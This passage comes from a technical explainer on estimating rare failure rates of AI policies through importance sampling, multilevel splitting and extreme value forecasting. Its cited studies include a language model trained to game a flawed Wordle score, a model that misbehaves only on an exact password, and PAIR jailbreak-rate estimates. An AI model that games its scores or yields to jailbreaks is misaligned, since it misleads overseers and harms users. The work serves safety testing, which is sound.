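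A tester who wants to estimate a failure probability should calculate the effective sample size from only the weights of rollouts that failed, since only these enter the estimate. In the earlier example, the policy fails when a standard normal disturbance exceeds 4, and the proposal is centred at 4. About 500 of 1,000 rollouts fail, and their weights have an effective sample size of about 180. The effective sample size of all 1,000 weights would usually be in single digits, because this proposal rarely produces the ordinary conditions that make up most of real use. That low value matters for estimating the policy's average score but not its failure probability.

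The effective sample size (ESS) of the failures also determines the estimated relative error, √(1/ESS − 1/n), which is about 7% in this example. The two numbers therefore carry the same information.

The Pareto diagnostic uses only the largest weights. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard description of extreme values, to the upper tail of the weights. According to *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018), the fit uses the largest min(S/5, 3√S) of S weights, or about 95 out of 1,000. The diagnostic is the estimated shape parameter, k. When k is positive, the share of weights above a high level t falls roughly as t^(−1/k), so doubling t cuts the share to a quarter if k is 0.5 but only to a half if k is 1. The m-th moment of the weights is finite only if k is below 1/m (*Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo*, 2026), so the variance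 is infinite once k reaches 0.5 and the mean is infinite once k reaches 1.

| Estimated k | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The estimate is probably stable |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but the estimate often works in practice |
| Above 0.7 | The estimate is unreliable |

The 0.7 threshold comes from experience. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) recommends a warning above 0.5 but reports good performance up to 0.7, and *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025) gives the same thresholds. These thresholds are less dependable in small samples because the original method averages the raw estimate of k with 0.5, counting 0.5 as ten extra observations. With 25 weights, the tail contains five, so a raw k of 0.9 becomes (5 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5)/15 = 0.63, which is below the 0.7 threshold.

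### Why the estimated error can be far too small

Testers often stop sampling once the estimated variance is low enough. Low estimated variance is necessary for convergence, but Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that it is a poor test of convergence. For any chosen tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall within it at or before a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, even if the proposal is so bad that the estimate needs vastly more rollouts.

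When a sample lacks the rare rollouts with very large weights, both the estimate and its estimated variance are too low. In the normal example with the proposal's centre moved to 8, a test of 450 rollouts has a true relative error of about 500%, but the formula above can never give more than 100% because the effective sample size can't be less than 1.

The weights show that this proposal is poor, since the effective sample size will usually be below 2. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend a diagnostic that is not an importance sampling estimate, and the largest normalised weight is one such diagnostic.

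They also show that importance sampling needs roughly e^D rollouts, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution and the proposal. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) applies this to rare events, where the target is the distribution of failures in real use. D is then the average of ln(w/μ) over those failures, where w is the weight and μ is the failure probability. Under plain Monte Carlo every weight is 1, so e^D is 1/μ, the average number of rollouts needed to see one failure. In the normal example, e^D is about 4 for the proposal centred at 4 and about 5,200 for the one centred at 8. With that many rollouts an estimate is no longer wildly wrong, but a relative error of 10% takes far more. The rule is also only approximate when the log weights vary widely.

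A tester can't calculate D without already knowing the failures. The perplexity of the failing weights estimates n/e^D from the sample, but like the estimated variance, it is unreliable if the sample lacks an important kind of failure.

### Judging a new policy from an old policy's logs

Developers may want to evaluate a new policy from recorded rollouts of an old one, for example because running the new one would put users at risk. The old policy then serves as the proposal, and the weight of a recorded rollout is

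w = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the probability that a policy takes action aₜ in state sₜ. Small differences accumulate here too. If the mismatch at each step would by itself reduce the effective sample size to 80% of n, and the steps are independent, 20 steps reduce it to about 1% of n.

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) tested whether the weights can show that a new policy is gaming its score. A small language model played Wordle, in which coloured tiles show which letters of a guess are in the hidden word. The flawed score gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place. A policy counted as gaming if this score rose while its true score, which rewarded quick solutions, fell. Seven attempts to produce gaming with reinforcement learning failed, so the experimenter trained the model to imitate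 a scripted cheat.

The logs contained 2,000 games by a reference policy that guessed at random 15% of the time, which gave every allowed word some chance of appearing. The table shows the effective sample size as a share of the 2,000 games. It also compares the flawed score estimated from the logs with the policy's actual score in play.

| New policy | Effective sample size | Estimated score | Actual score |
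|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different, about as good | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 |
| Trained on a flawed score, not gaming | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 |
| Worse player | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Much better player | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Gaming, lightly trained | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Gaming, solves more games | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Gaming, rarely solves | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

A value of 0.00 means that the 2,000 games gave an effective sample of fewer than ten. The logs therefore barely cover what the gaming policies do, and a developer would have to test those policies directly. But the better player also fell below the 0.05 threshold the experimenter had set in advance, while the worse player passed. A low effective sample size shows that a policy has moved away from the logged behaviour, and that change can be an improvement.

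A collapse also doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong. Two of the four estimates below the threshold were correct to three decimals and one was off by 0.12, but a developer with only the logs couldn't have known which estimates were accurate. These estimates divide by the sum of the weights. An unnormalised version, which is closer to the formula for failure probabilities, gave 0.19 for the gaming policy that solves more games, whose actual score was 0.52.

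The experimenter then looked for a diagnostic specific to gaming. A gaming policy might stand out only because it is further from the reference policy, so the experimenter compared it with a harmless policy at a similar distance. This harmless policy was created by making the slightly different policy's guesses less random, which gave its weights nearly the same variance as those of the gaming policy that solves more games. Effective sample size separated the two perfectly across 20 subsets of the logs. But a diagnostic counted as specific to gaming only if it also tracked the gap between the flawed score and the true quality clearly better than it tracked the variance of the weights. None of the six diagnostics met this requirement. Effective sample size came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 in absolute value, below the required 0.50.

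That failure is only moderate evidence against the diagnostics, because the experiment estimated the gaming policy's gap with the same collapsed weights. Even a diagnostic that can detect gaming could have failed. The experiment also used only one random seed and one very small model.

A simpler measure, the share of a new policy's chosen words that the reference policy would pick only when guessing at random, did line up with the quality of play. This share was at most 5% for the harmless policies, 12% for the worse player and 15% to 16% for the ones that gamed the score. The pattern might not hold for a policy that games the score using ordinary guesses, but the experimenter did not build one.

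Developers of language models often do not have to rely on logs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that generating new answers is cheap and expert grading is expensive, so developers can run the new model and score its answers with a cheap judge calibrated against a smaller set of expert grades. It also warns that even when the effective sample size is high, the logs may not cover the answers the new policy tends to produce.

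### Healthy weights, wrong answer

A small change to the normal example produces this error. Suppose the policy fails when the disturbance is above 4 or below −3.5. The region below −3.5 has a probability of 0.000233, so the total failure probability is 0.000264. The tester knows only about failures above 4 and keeps the proposal centred there.

That proposal produces a disturbance below −3.5 about once in 31 trillion rollouts, so a test of 1,000 rollouts will look exactly as it did before the change. The failures have an effective sample size of about 180, and the largest normalised weight is about 1%. The Pareto shape is negative, which indicates a tail with no extreme weights. The estimated relative error is 7%, but the estimate of 0.0000317 is about an eighth of the true value.

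If a rollout did land below −3.5, its weight would be at least 3.6 billion, and the estimate from 1,000 rollouts would be at least 3.6 million, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. The estimator is unbiased only because its expected value includes these huge estimates, which are so rare that no tester will ever see one.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, but a test of moderate size almost always gives a small estimated error and an estimate close to the probability of the known region alone.

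The same error occurs when an algorithm chooses the proposal. Arief and colleagues tested several methods on a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single-peaked proposal found only one region and underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, even though its estimated relative error was below 5% in most settings. The method was accurate with a two-peaked proposal.

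A missed region does not always matter. If the second region began at −5 instead of −3.5, ignoring it would lower the estimate by less than 1%. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that theorists have been too strict in requiring a proposal to cover every region. They show that, under standard conditions, covering only the most likely failures is enough for an accurate estimate with a moderate number of rollouts. This is useful when there are too many regions to find, but the tester must know which failures are the most likely. In the example with −3.5, the tester had found the less likely region, and the weights did not reveal this. Bai and colleagues caution that their approach risks underestimation.

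The weights also can't reveal a mistake in the assumed distribution of real conditions. In *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification*, Aditri (2026) estimated extreme financial losses with a normal distribution when the simulated returns had heavier tails. The estimates varied little but were systematically too low. In the one-region example, a disturbance above 4 would be about 56 times more likely under a Student-t distribution with the same variance as the normal distribution and five degrees of freedom, the heaviest tail Aditri used.

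### A check that looks outside the sample

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, studied this blind spot in neural samplers, networks that learn to draw from a distribution given by a formula. One target had eight separate peaks in 16 dimensions. Trained networks that reached only two of them had effective sample sizes of 0.91n to 0.97n, although they missed 78% to 87% of the target's probability.

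Xu proves that a sampler can have a perfect effective sample size however much of the target it misses. If it reproduces part of the target exactly and never visits the rest, all its weights are equal, so its effective sample size is n, the number of samples drawn. The effective sample size does fall when a sampler visits every peak but in the wrong proportions. In one such case, with 64% of the probability in the wrong place, it fell to 0.14n.

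Xu's proposed check looks for the peaks independently of the sampler:

1. Start an optimiser from many random points and let each run climb to a peak of the target.
2. Estimate the probability pⱼ around each peak from its height and curvature.
3. Draw from the sampler and record the share qⱼ of draws nearest to each peak.
4. Add up the shortfalls, Σ max(pⱼ − qⱼ, 0), to estimate the missing probability.

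The check also tests whether the search was thorough enough by comparing its results with those from a quarter as many starting points. Xu treats the answer as unreliable if the number of peaks or their total probability is at least 10% higher with the full set of starting points, or if peaks that only one run reached hold at least 5% of the probability.

The check worked well on three artificial targets with known answers. Across 60 runs, it marked 16 answers as reliable, and 15 of those were within 0.01 of the true missing probability. It also rejected many accurate answers, especially from smaller searches, but these mistakes only make the search longer. With 256 starting points, the check took 2.7% of the computation used to train the sampler.

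A search can pass its reliability test and still have missed a peak. If each of R runs has less than a 1 in R chance of reaching a peak, the search and the test will both probably miss it. Xu proves that no method can rule out an unseen peak using finitely many evaluations of the target. The test also failed on a model of a 13-atom cluster with about 1,500 energy minima. At temperatures where several minima mattered, the share of the probability that the search found varied too much between attempts to be useful.

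Testers usually can't apply this check directly to a learned policy, because it needs derivatives of the target, and a simulator that returns only success or failure provides none. They can apply the same idea to failures found by a separate search, by calculating the weight each would have had under the proposal. In the two-region example, a failure found at −3.5 would have a weight of 3.6 billion, which is enough to reveal a gap in the proposal's coverage that couldn't be seen from the 1,000 healthy weights.

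### Defensive mixtures and several proposals

A defensive mixture draws a small share α of the rollouts from the real distribution p and the rest from the proposal q. The weight becomes

w(x) = p(x) / [αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x)]

and can't exceed 1/α. If α is 0.1, no weight is above 10, and the variance of the estimate is at most about ten times that of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of rollouts.

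This limits the damage from a missed region but may not reveal the region quickly. In the two-region example, a mixture with α = 0.1 produces a failure below −3.5 about once in 43,000 rollouts. A test of 1,000 rollouts has a 98% chance of missing the region and still giving an estimate eight times too low. If one does appear, its weight of nearly 10 raises the estimate to about 0.01, which is 38 times too high. The effective sample size then drops to about 1, so the tester at least knows something is wrong.

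When testers know about several failure regions, they can use a proposal for each. If half the rollouts come from a normal distribution centred at 4 and half from one centred at −3.5, about 680 rollouts estimate the total failure probability with a relative error of 10%, compared with about 378,000 for plain Monte Carlo. The denominator of each weight should be the average density of all the proposals. A draw from the proposal at 4 that lands below −3.5 then has a weight of at most 0.0044 instead of one in the billions.

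Using many proposals does not guarantee coverage, since they may all end up in the same place. When Mousavi and Elvira put five proposals on one peak of a five-peak target, the effective sample size was 0.73n, only slightly below the 0.79n they got with one proposal on each peak. Their alternative measure, the effective number of proposals, is lower when samples from different proposals overlap. It was about 1 when all five proposals were on the same peak and 5 when each was on its own peak.

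They also used this number to decide when to move some of the proposals during sampling. Starting with 50 proposals on one peak, the standard method reached 3.6 of the five peaks on average, while the version with their trigger reached 4.9. A trigger based on effective sample size did almost as well, with 4.75, but moved proposals 22 times per run, compared with about once for theirs. The new measure can't show how many regions exist, because five well-separated proposals score 5 even if the target has ten peaks.

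### Upper bounds that count untested conditions as failures

Arief and colleagues guard against undetected underestimation by estimating an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. Their method assumes monotonicity, meaning that if the policy fails under some set of disturbances, it also fails when any of them is more extreme and none is milder. A safe rollout then shows that all milder combinations are safe too. For example, if a policy copes with disturbances of 3 and 2, it must also cope with 2.5 and 1. The method treats every combination that no rollout has shown to be safe, directly or by this inference, as a possible failure.

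In the two-region example, suppose the policy succeeds in tests at disturbances of 3.9 and −3.4. If larger disturbances are always worse on each side of zero, everything between these values is safe. The failure probability is therefore at most the probability of a disturbance above 3.9 or below −3.4. This bound is 0.000385, about 46% above the true value. A tester who ran nothing on the negative side would have to count that whole side as possible failures, which would push the bound above 0.5 and make the gap in testing obvious.

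The boundary of the untested region becomes very jagged when there are many disturbances. Arief and colleagues train a neural network to draw a simpler boundary that still includes every possible failure. An optimiser then finds the most likely point in each part of the enlarged region, and importance sampling with one proposal per point estimates the region's probability. This stage needs no further rollouts of the policy, because the network determines which conditions lie inside the region. If the network is poor, the bound is looser but still valid, apart from sampling error.

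On the two-dimensional problem, the bounds contained the true value in every setting, even though the method started with samples from the single-peaked proposal that had missed a region. Arief and colleagues also simulated a car following a human driver whose acceleration changes at random 15 times in a minute. They report that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, would be enough to assess whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, while plain Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months. But 10,000 plain Monte Carlo runs produced no crashes, so the bounds could not be checked against a reference value. They also describe this task as only close to monotone, so the guarantee does not strictly apply.

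The bound can be too low if the monotonicity assumption is wrong. For example, a driving policy might stop the car in thick fog but keep driving in moderate fog and sometimes crash. After a safe rollout in thick fog, the method would classify moderate fog as safe, and the bound would leave out real failures. The assumption is most plausible for quantities such as sensor error or how hard the car ahead brakes. For a language model, the assumption is hard even to state, because prompts have no natural order from mild to extreme.

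## How does splitting a rare failure into stages make it measurable?

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution that already produces the important failures. Multilevel splitting starts from ordinary conditions and approaches failure in stages. If a simulated humanoid falls once in 100,000 rollouts, a tester can estimate how often it sways, how often a sway becomes a stumble, and so on up to a fall, then multiply the fractions. If there are five stages and each is reached from the previous one a tenth of the time, the product is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, but each stage is common enough to measure.

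Let F₁, F₂, …, F_L be sets of rollouts, each contained in the one before, where F_L is the failure event. Then

P(F_L) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_L | F_{L−1})

### The algorithm

The tester needs a score that rises as a rollout gets closer to failure, such as how far the humanoid's head drops. Subset simulation, the version that Beck and Zuev recommend for systems with many random inputs, chooses its thresholds as it goes:

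1. Draw 1,000 sets of conditions from the real distribution, run the policy on each and score the rollouts.
2. Keep the 100 with the highest scores. The score that separates them from the rest becomes the first threshold.
3. Make nine perturbed copies from each survivor, all of which must also pass the threshold. The batch is back to 1,000.
4. Raise the threshold so that 100 of the new batch pass, and repeat until at least 100 rollouts in a batch are failures.
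5. Multiply together 0.1 for each threshold and the share of the last batch that failed.

In the earlier example, where the policy fails if a standard normal disturbance exceeds 4, the thresholds settle near 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. About 31.7% of disturbances above 3.72 are also above 4, so the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.317 = 0.0000317, which matches the true failure probability.

The copies in step 3 have to follow the real distribution of conditions that pass the threshold, or the next fraction will be wrong. The Metropolis algorithm ensures this. Suppose a survivor has a disturbance of 1.5 and the threshold is 1.28. A disturbance of 1.9 is about half as likely in real use as 1.5, so the algorithm accepts a proposed move to 1.9 about half the time. It always accepts a move to 1.4, which is more likely than 1.5. It rejects a move to 1.1, which is below the threshold. After any rejection, it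 counts 1.5 again.

Another version copies a rollout when it crosses the threshold and gives each copy fresh randomness from then on. This avoids rerunning the first part, but the simulator must be able to restart from the middle of a rollout. The copies also share whatever was fixed at the start, such as the shape of a race track, so this version suits failures that develop during a rollout better than those that depend on a rare starting condition.

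### How precise is the product?

With 1,000 independent samples, a stage with a probability of 0.1 has a relative error of √(0.9/100) = 9.5%. The squared errors of the stages add up, so five such stages have a relative error of √(5 × 0.009) = 21%. The test takes 4,600 rollouts, with 1,000 for the first stage and 900 for each of the four later stages, which reuse 100 survivors from the stage before. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 2.2 million rollouts for the same precision.

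The true error is larger because rollouts descended from the same survivor tend to resemble each other, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent ones. In Beck and Zuev's error formula, this correlation multiplies the squared error by 1 + γ, where γ is about 3 if the perturbations are a suitable size. A batch of 1,000 then provides about as much information as 250 independent samples, and the relative error doubles to just over 40%. Plain Monte Carlo reaches that precision with about half a million rollouts.

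The problem gets worse if the perturbations are so small that the copies barely differ from their parents, or so large that most copies fail the test in step 3 and the algorithm counts the same rollout repeatedly. Beck and Zuev suggest aiming for an acceptance rate of 30% to 50%.

The table applies their formula to different failure rates.

| Failure probability | Plain rollouts replaced by one splitting rollout |
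|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 110 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 800 |

Splitting is worth using only for failures rarer than about one in 1,000. The same run also estimates the probability of reaching each milder threshold along the way, which shows how quickly the probability falls as outcomes get worse.

Splitting works better than importance sampling with many random inputs. Beck and Zuev compared the two on equations for fluid convection with random forcing, where failure meant leaving a bounded region. Importance sampling estimated the failure probability accurately with 10 random inputs, but its estimate was far too low with 100. In separate runs with milder forcing and 50 to 1,000 inputs, subset simulation, a form of splitting, gave an estimate even where 10,000 plain runs produced no failures. The version of splitting that restarts rollouts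 partway through gave an estimate of zero in the hardest cases.

### Gradual stages for rockets and racing cars

A hard threshold treats a rollout just below it the same as one nowhere near failure. In 2020, Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues replaced hard thresholds with gradual ones in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. Their score f(x) falls as a rollout gets more dangerous, and the policy fails if f(x) is at or below γ (a failure threshold here, unrelated to the γ above). At stage k, they sample from a distribution proportional to

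p(x) exp(−βₖ max(f(x) − γ, 0))

where p is the real distribution. β starts at zero and rises at each stage, which makes safe conditions less and less likely but leaves the relative likelihood of different failures unchanged.

At each stage, the method resamples the current conditions to favour the more dangerous ones. It then moves them using the gradient of f, which shows which small changes bring failure closer, and trains a neural network to map the samples to a standard bell curve. This mapping makes successive distributions overlap more, so the ratio between their total probabilities is easier to estimate. The failure probability is the product of these ratios and the share of the final samples that fail.

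Sinha and colleagues compared the method with plain Monte Carlo and ordinary multilevel splitting on six problems, giving each method the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table shows the typical relative error over ten trials.

| Problem | Failure rate per 100,000 | Plain Monte Carlo | Ordinary splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function | 0.36 | 109% | 13% | 7% |
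| MountainCar | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car racing, agent 1 | about 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Car racing, agent 2 | about 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

To match neural bridge sampling, plain Monte Carlo would need about 100 times as many runs on the first rocket design, but only two to three times as many on MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Ordinary splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo on MountainCar because the failure region is so irregular that the method's copies explored it badly.

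MountainCar also shows how narrow a formal proof can be. Another team had proved that the car's neural network controller scores above 90 from every starting position if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller missed that score in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs.

The two racing agents resemble policies A and B. Their average rewards are 903 and 899, but agent 1 is more than twice as likely as agent 2 to score 150 or less. In the reference test of 2 million rollouts per agent, agent 1 scored that low about 50 times and agent 2 about 19 times. With so few failures the ratio is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The racing simulator does not provide gradients, so Sinha and colleagues had to approximate them with a statistical model fitted to earlier runs.

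### Splitting a language model's answers

Splitting suits language models because a tester can copy a half-finished answer and continue it any number of times. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that physicists developed to simulate proteins. The method keeps a fixed number of partial answers, each with a weight, and pauses every few tokens to group them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones, so that every group has about the same number.

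Suppose there are 100 partial answers with a weight of 0.01 each, and 98 look harmless while two look dangerous. The method resamples them into 50 of each kind. The 50 dangerous ones share the weight of the original two, 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If ten of these end up harmful and none of the others do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 10 × 0.0004 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

Resampling preserves each group's total weight, and every new token comes from the unmodified model. The estimate is therefore unbiased however the tester forms the groups, and bad groups only make it noisier. Liu and colleagues found that a harm score is a poor guide early on because the first few words of an answer reveal little. They therefore grouped early partial answers by the model's internal activations and switched to the harm score later. (They also mention work that applies splitting to the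 activations themselves.)

The first test estimated how often TinyStories-33M, a very small model, writes a toxic story from a harmless opening. Each run used 14,336 stories and was repeated 40 times. The test compared weighted ensembles with twisted SMC and the method of Angell and colleagues, both of which learn a proposal. The estimates below are rates per 100,000, and the reference value is 1.24.

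| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Runs that gave zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Weighted ensemble, harm score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |

The close agreement in the last row is partly luck. The reference value comes from about a million plain samples, only about 13 of which were toxic, so it has a relative error of about 28%. A single run of the best method also has a standard deviation larger than the rate it measures.

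Plain sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 and would return zero 84% of the time. The best weighted ensemble is therefore about as precise as plain sampling with twice the budget, which is the gain Liu and colleagues report. By the same calculation, both proposal-based methods and the version that used only the harm score were less precise than plain sampling.

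The second test used requests from StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful prompts, in five runs of 1,024 answers each. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Type of request | Reference rate | Weighted ensemble | Angell and colleagues | Twisted SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 1.79% | 1.18% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 2.13% | 0.79% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% | 0% |

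The weighted ensemble came closest each time, but these failures are not rare. Plain sampling with 1,024 answers would have a relative error of about 19% on the first request and 16% on the second, so a tester would gain little from the more complicated method. For illegal goods, plain sampling would have a relative error of about 62%, while the weighted ensemble's estimates varied by only about 27% of the reference rate.

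The method has a clearer advantage when testers change their definition of failure. For another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. When they reused the old samples, both proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because the proposals had concentrated on the original failures. Weighted ensembles that used activations gave estimates within about 2% of the reference rate.

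### Learning what counts as close to failure

Engineers can often tell how close a bridge is to collapse, but there is no obvious way to measure how close a conversation is to a jailbreak. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to learn such a measure in *SCARCE*. A neural network converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and a "ruler" scores how close that embedding is to the embeddings of known failures. Subset simulation then uses this score to set its thresholds.

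The first test of SCARCE used a network that reads handwritten digits and estimated how often small changes to an image make it misread the digit. On 100 images, the average failure rate was 0.403%. The best ruler had an average error of about 0.001 percentage points, roughly 500 times smaller than the error of a traditional version of subset simulation. Much of this gap arose because the traditional version's failure threshold was too loose, so it estimated the rate at 0.96%. The failures were also common enough that plain Monte Carlo could measure an average rate of 0.4% with a relative error of 10% in about 25,000 runs, while SCARCE's reported query counts exceeded 660,000.

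The second test concerned jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, attacked it with PAIR, a method that keeps rewording a harmful request over up to 20 turns. A third model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the answers and provided the embeddings. Here SCARCE estimates the probability of a substitute event A, in which the ruler's score passes a set level, and corrects it using labelled examples:

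P(jailbreak) = P(A) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of A that consists of real jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that fall in A. If A has a probability of 1 in 1,000, with 80% precision and 50% recall, the estimated jailbreak rate is 1.6 in 1,000.

The best ruler came within 2.6% of the reference values on average, compared with 56.6% for a ruler carried over from the digit experiment. But the reference values are uncertain by about 28%, and they are low only because Wang and colleagues multiplied PAIR's success rates of 5% to 25% by an assumed share of users who attack the model, as low as one in 1,000. The correction also uses labelled examples from the distribution being estimated, which accounts for some of the agreement. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different style of attack, the error was about 42% with the old correction and 2.9% with a new one.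 The test therefore provides little evidence about jailbreaks so rare that nobody has labelled examples of them.

SCARCE has a statistical guarantee that covers only overestimates. For any chosen δ, the chance that the estimate ever reaches 1/δ times the true probability is at most δ, no matter when the tester stops. With δ = 0.05, an estimate of one in 100,000 implies with 95% confidence that the true rate is above one in 2 million. The guarantee gives no upper limit on the true rate, which safety decisions usually need. It also assumes that the estimated fraction at each stage is not too high on average, and it does not cover errors in the precision and recall figures.

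### When the stages lead the wrong way

Splitting does not help with abrupt failures. Suppose a language model misbehaves only when a prompt contains an exact password. Prompts with nearly the right password produce ordinary answers, so the method cannot use a score based on the answers to choose which prompts to keep. A partly useful score has a similar problem at its last step. If the score narrows the search to a set of conditions with a probability of one in ten, but only one in 10,000 cases in that set fails, a batch of 1,000 such cases contains no failure about 90% of the time.

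A misleading score is more dangerous because it can produce a plausible wrong answer. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) gives an example with two standard normal disturbances, in which the system fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first failure accounts for about 99% of the total failure probability of 3.19 in 100,000. But the score changes sharply as the second disturbance rises to 2, and barely changes with the first until that passes 3.5. The early stages therefore keep rollouts with a large second disturbance and discard those approaching the more likely failure.

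With 500 samples per stage, most runs of subset simulation ended up near the minor failure and gave estimates that were far too low. The typical error over 10,000 runs was a factor of about 80. The average estimate was almost exactly right, but only because a few runs gave very high ones.

Kanjilal and Bect's directional subset simulation divides the space of conditions into bins according to their direction from the origin. Each bin has its own thresholds, so rollouts in one direction can't displace those in another. The method estimates the failure probability in each bin and adds up the estimates. With two well-chosen bins, the typical error fell from a factor of 80 to about 3, with only 6% more runs of the system. With 4,000 samples per stage, the error fell from a factor of about 5 to 1.5.

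In a second example, four equally likely kinds of failure were in different corners of the space. Ordinary subset simulation missed some of them but still gave a good estimate of the total failure probability, because the four corners are identical and the fraction of rollouts that pass each threshold is the same in one corner as in all four. Importance sampling would have left the probability of any missed corner out of its estimate. The directional method found all four kinds, but its estimate was slightly worse because it had to set more thresholds with the same number of samples.

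The bins have to separate the failures from one another. When Kanjilal and Bect divided the first example so that the main failure shared a bin with half of the minor one, the typical error went back to a factor of about 80. Engineers who know how a system tends to fail can choose bins accordingly. Without that knowledge, the obvious choice is to split every input into positive and negative values. The number of bins then doubles with each input, so a policy with 20 random inputs would need about a million.

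## Can the rate of a failure be estimated before it has been seen?

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting need far fewer rollouts than plain Monte Carlo, but both still need some rollouts to fail. Some researchers try to estimate a failure rate without observing any failures. One approach measures how close ordinary queries come to causing a failure, then extrapolates to the rarer queries that might cause one. Another calculates the failure probability from a network's weights or from its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each input. Each approach relies on an assumption in place of observed failures.

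### Extreme value theory

Flood engineers may need to know how high a river rises once in 1,000 years when they have only 100 years of records. Extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave, gives them a principled way to extrapolate. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three kinds of distribution. The Weibull kind has an upper limit. The Fréchet kind has a heavy tail, so a new record can be several times the old one. The Gumbel kind lies between them and covers many familiar cases, such as samples from a bell curve.

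The Gumbel case is convenient because its tail becomes a straight line on the right kind of graph. For a Gumbel distribution with location m and scale s, the share of values above x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − m)/s))

When x is large, this is very close to e^(−(x − m)/s), so ln S(x) ≈ −(x − m)/s. An analyst can plot the logarithm of the share against x, fit a line to the highest values in the sample, and extend the line beyond the largest value observed. The generalised Pareto distribution, which the Pareto diagnostic fits to importance weights, comes from the same theory. Its shape parameter k is zero in the Gumbel case.

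### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this idea to predict how a language model will behave over many more queries than a developer can test. They extrapolated the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one randomly sampled answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is producing one particular sentence, a tester can measure this chance without seeing the model produce it. The model assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence, so a chance of one in a billion is as easy to measure as a chance of one in two.

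The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p but has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries, set the share to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability.

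Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 about 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line holds, the exponent shrinks by a third of its current value each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
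| 100 (tested) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues also use the same line to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one harmful answer appears when each query gets a single answer. This chance can be high even if no individual query is very likely to produce a harmful answer.

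### How accurate were the forecasts?

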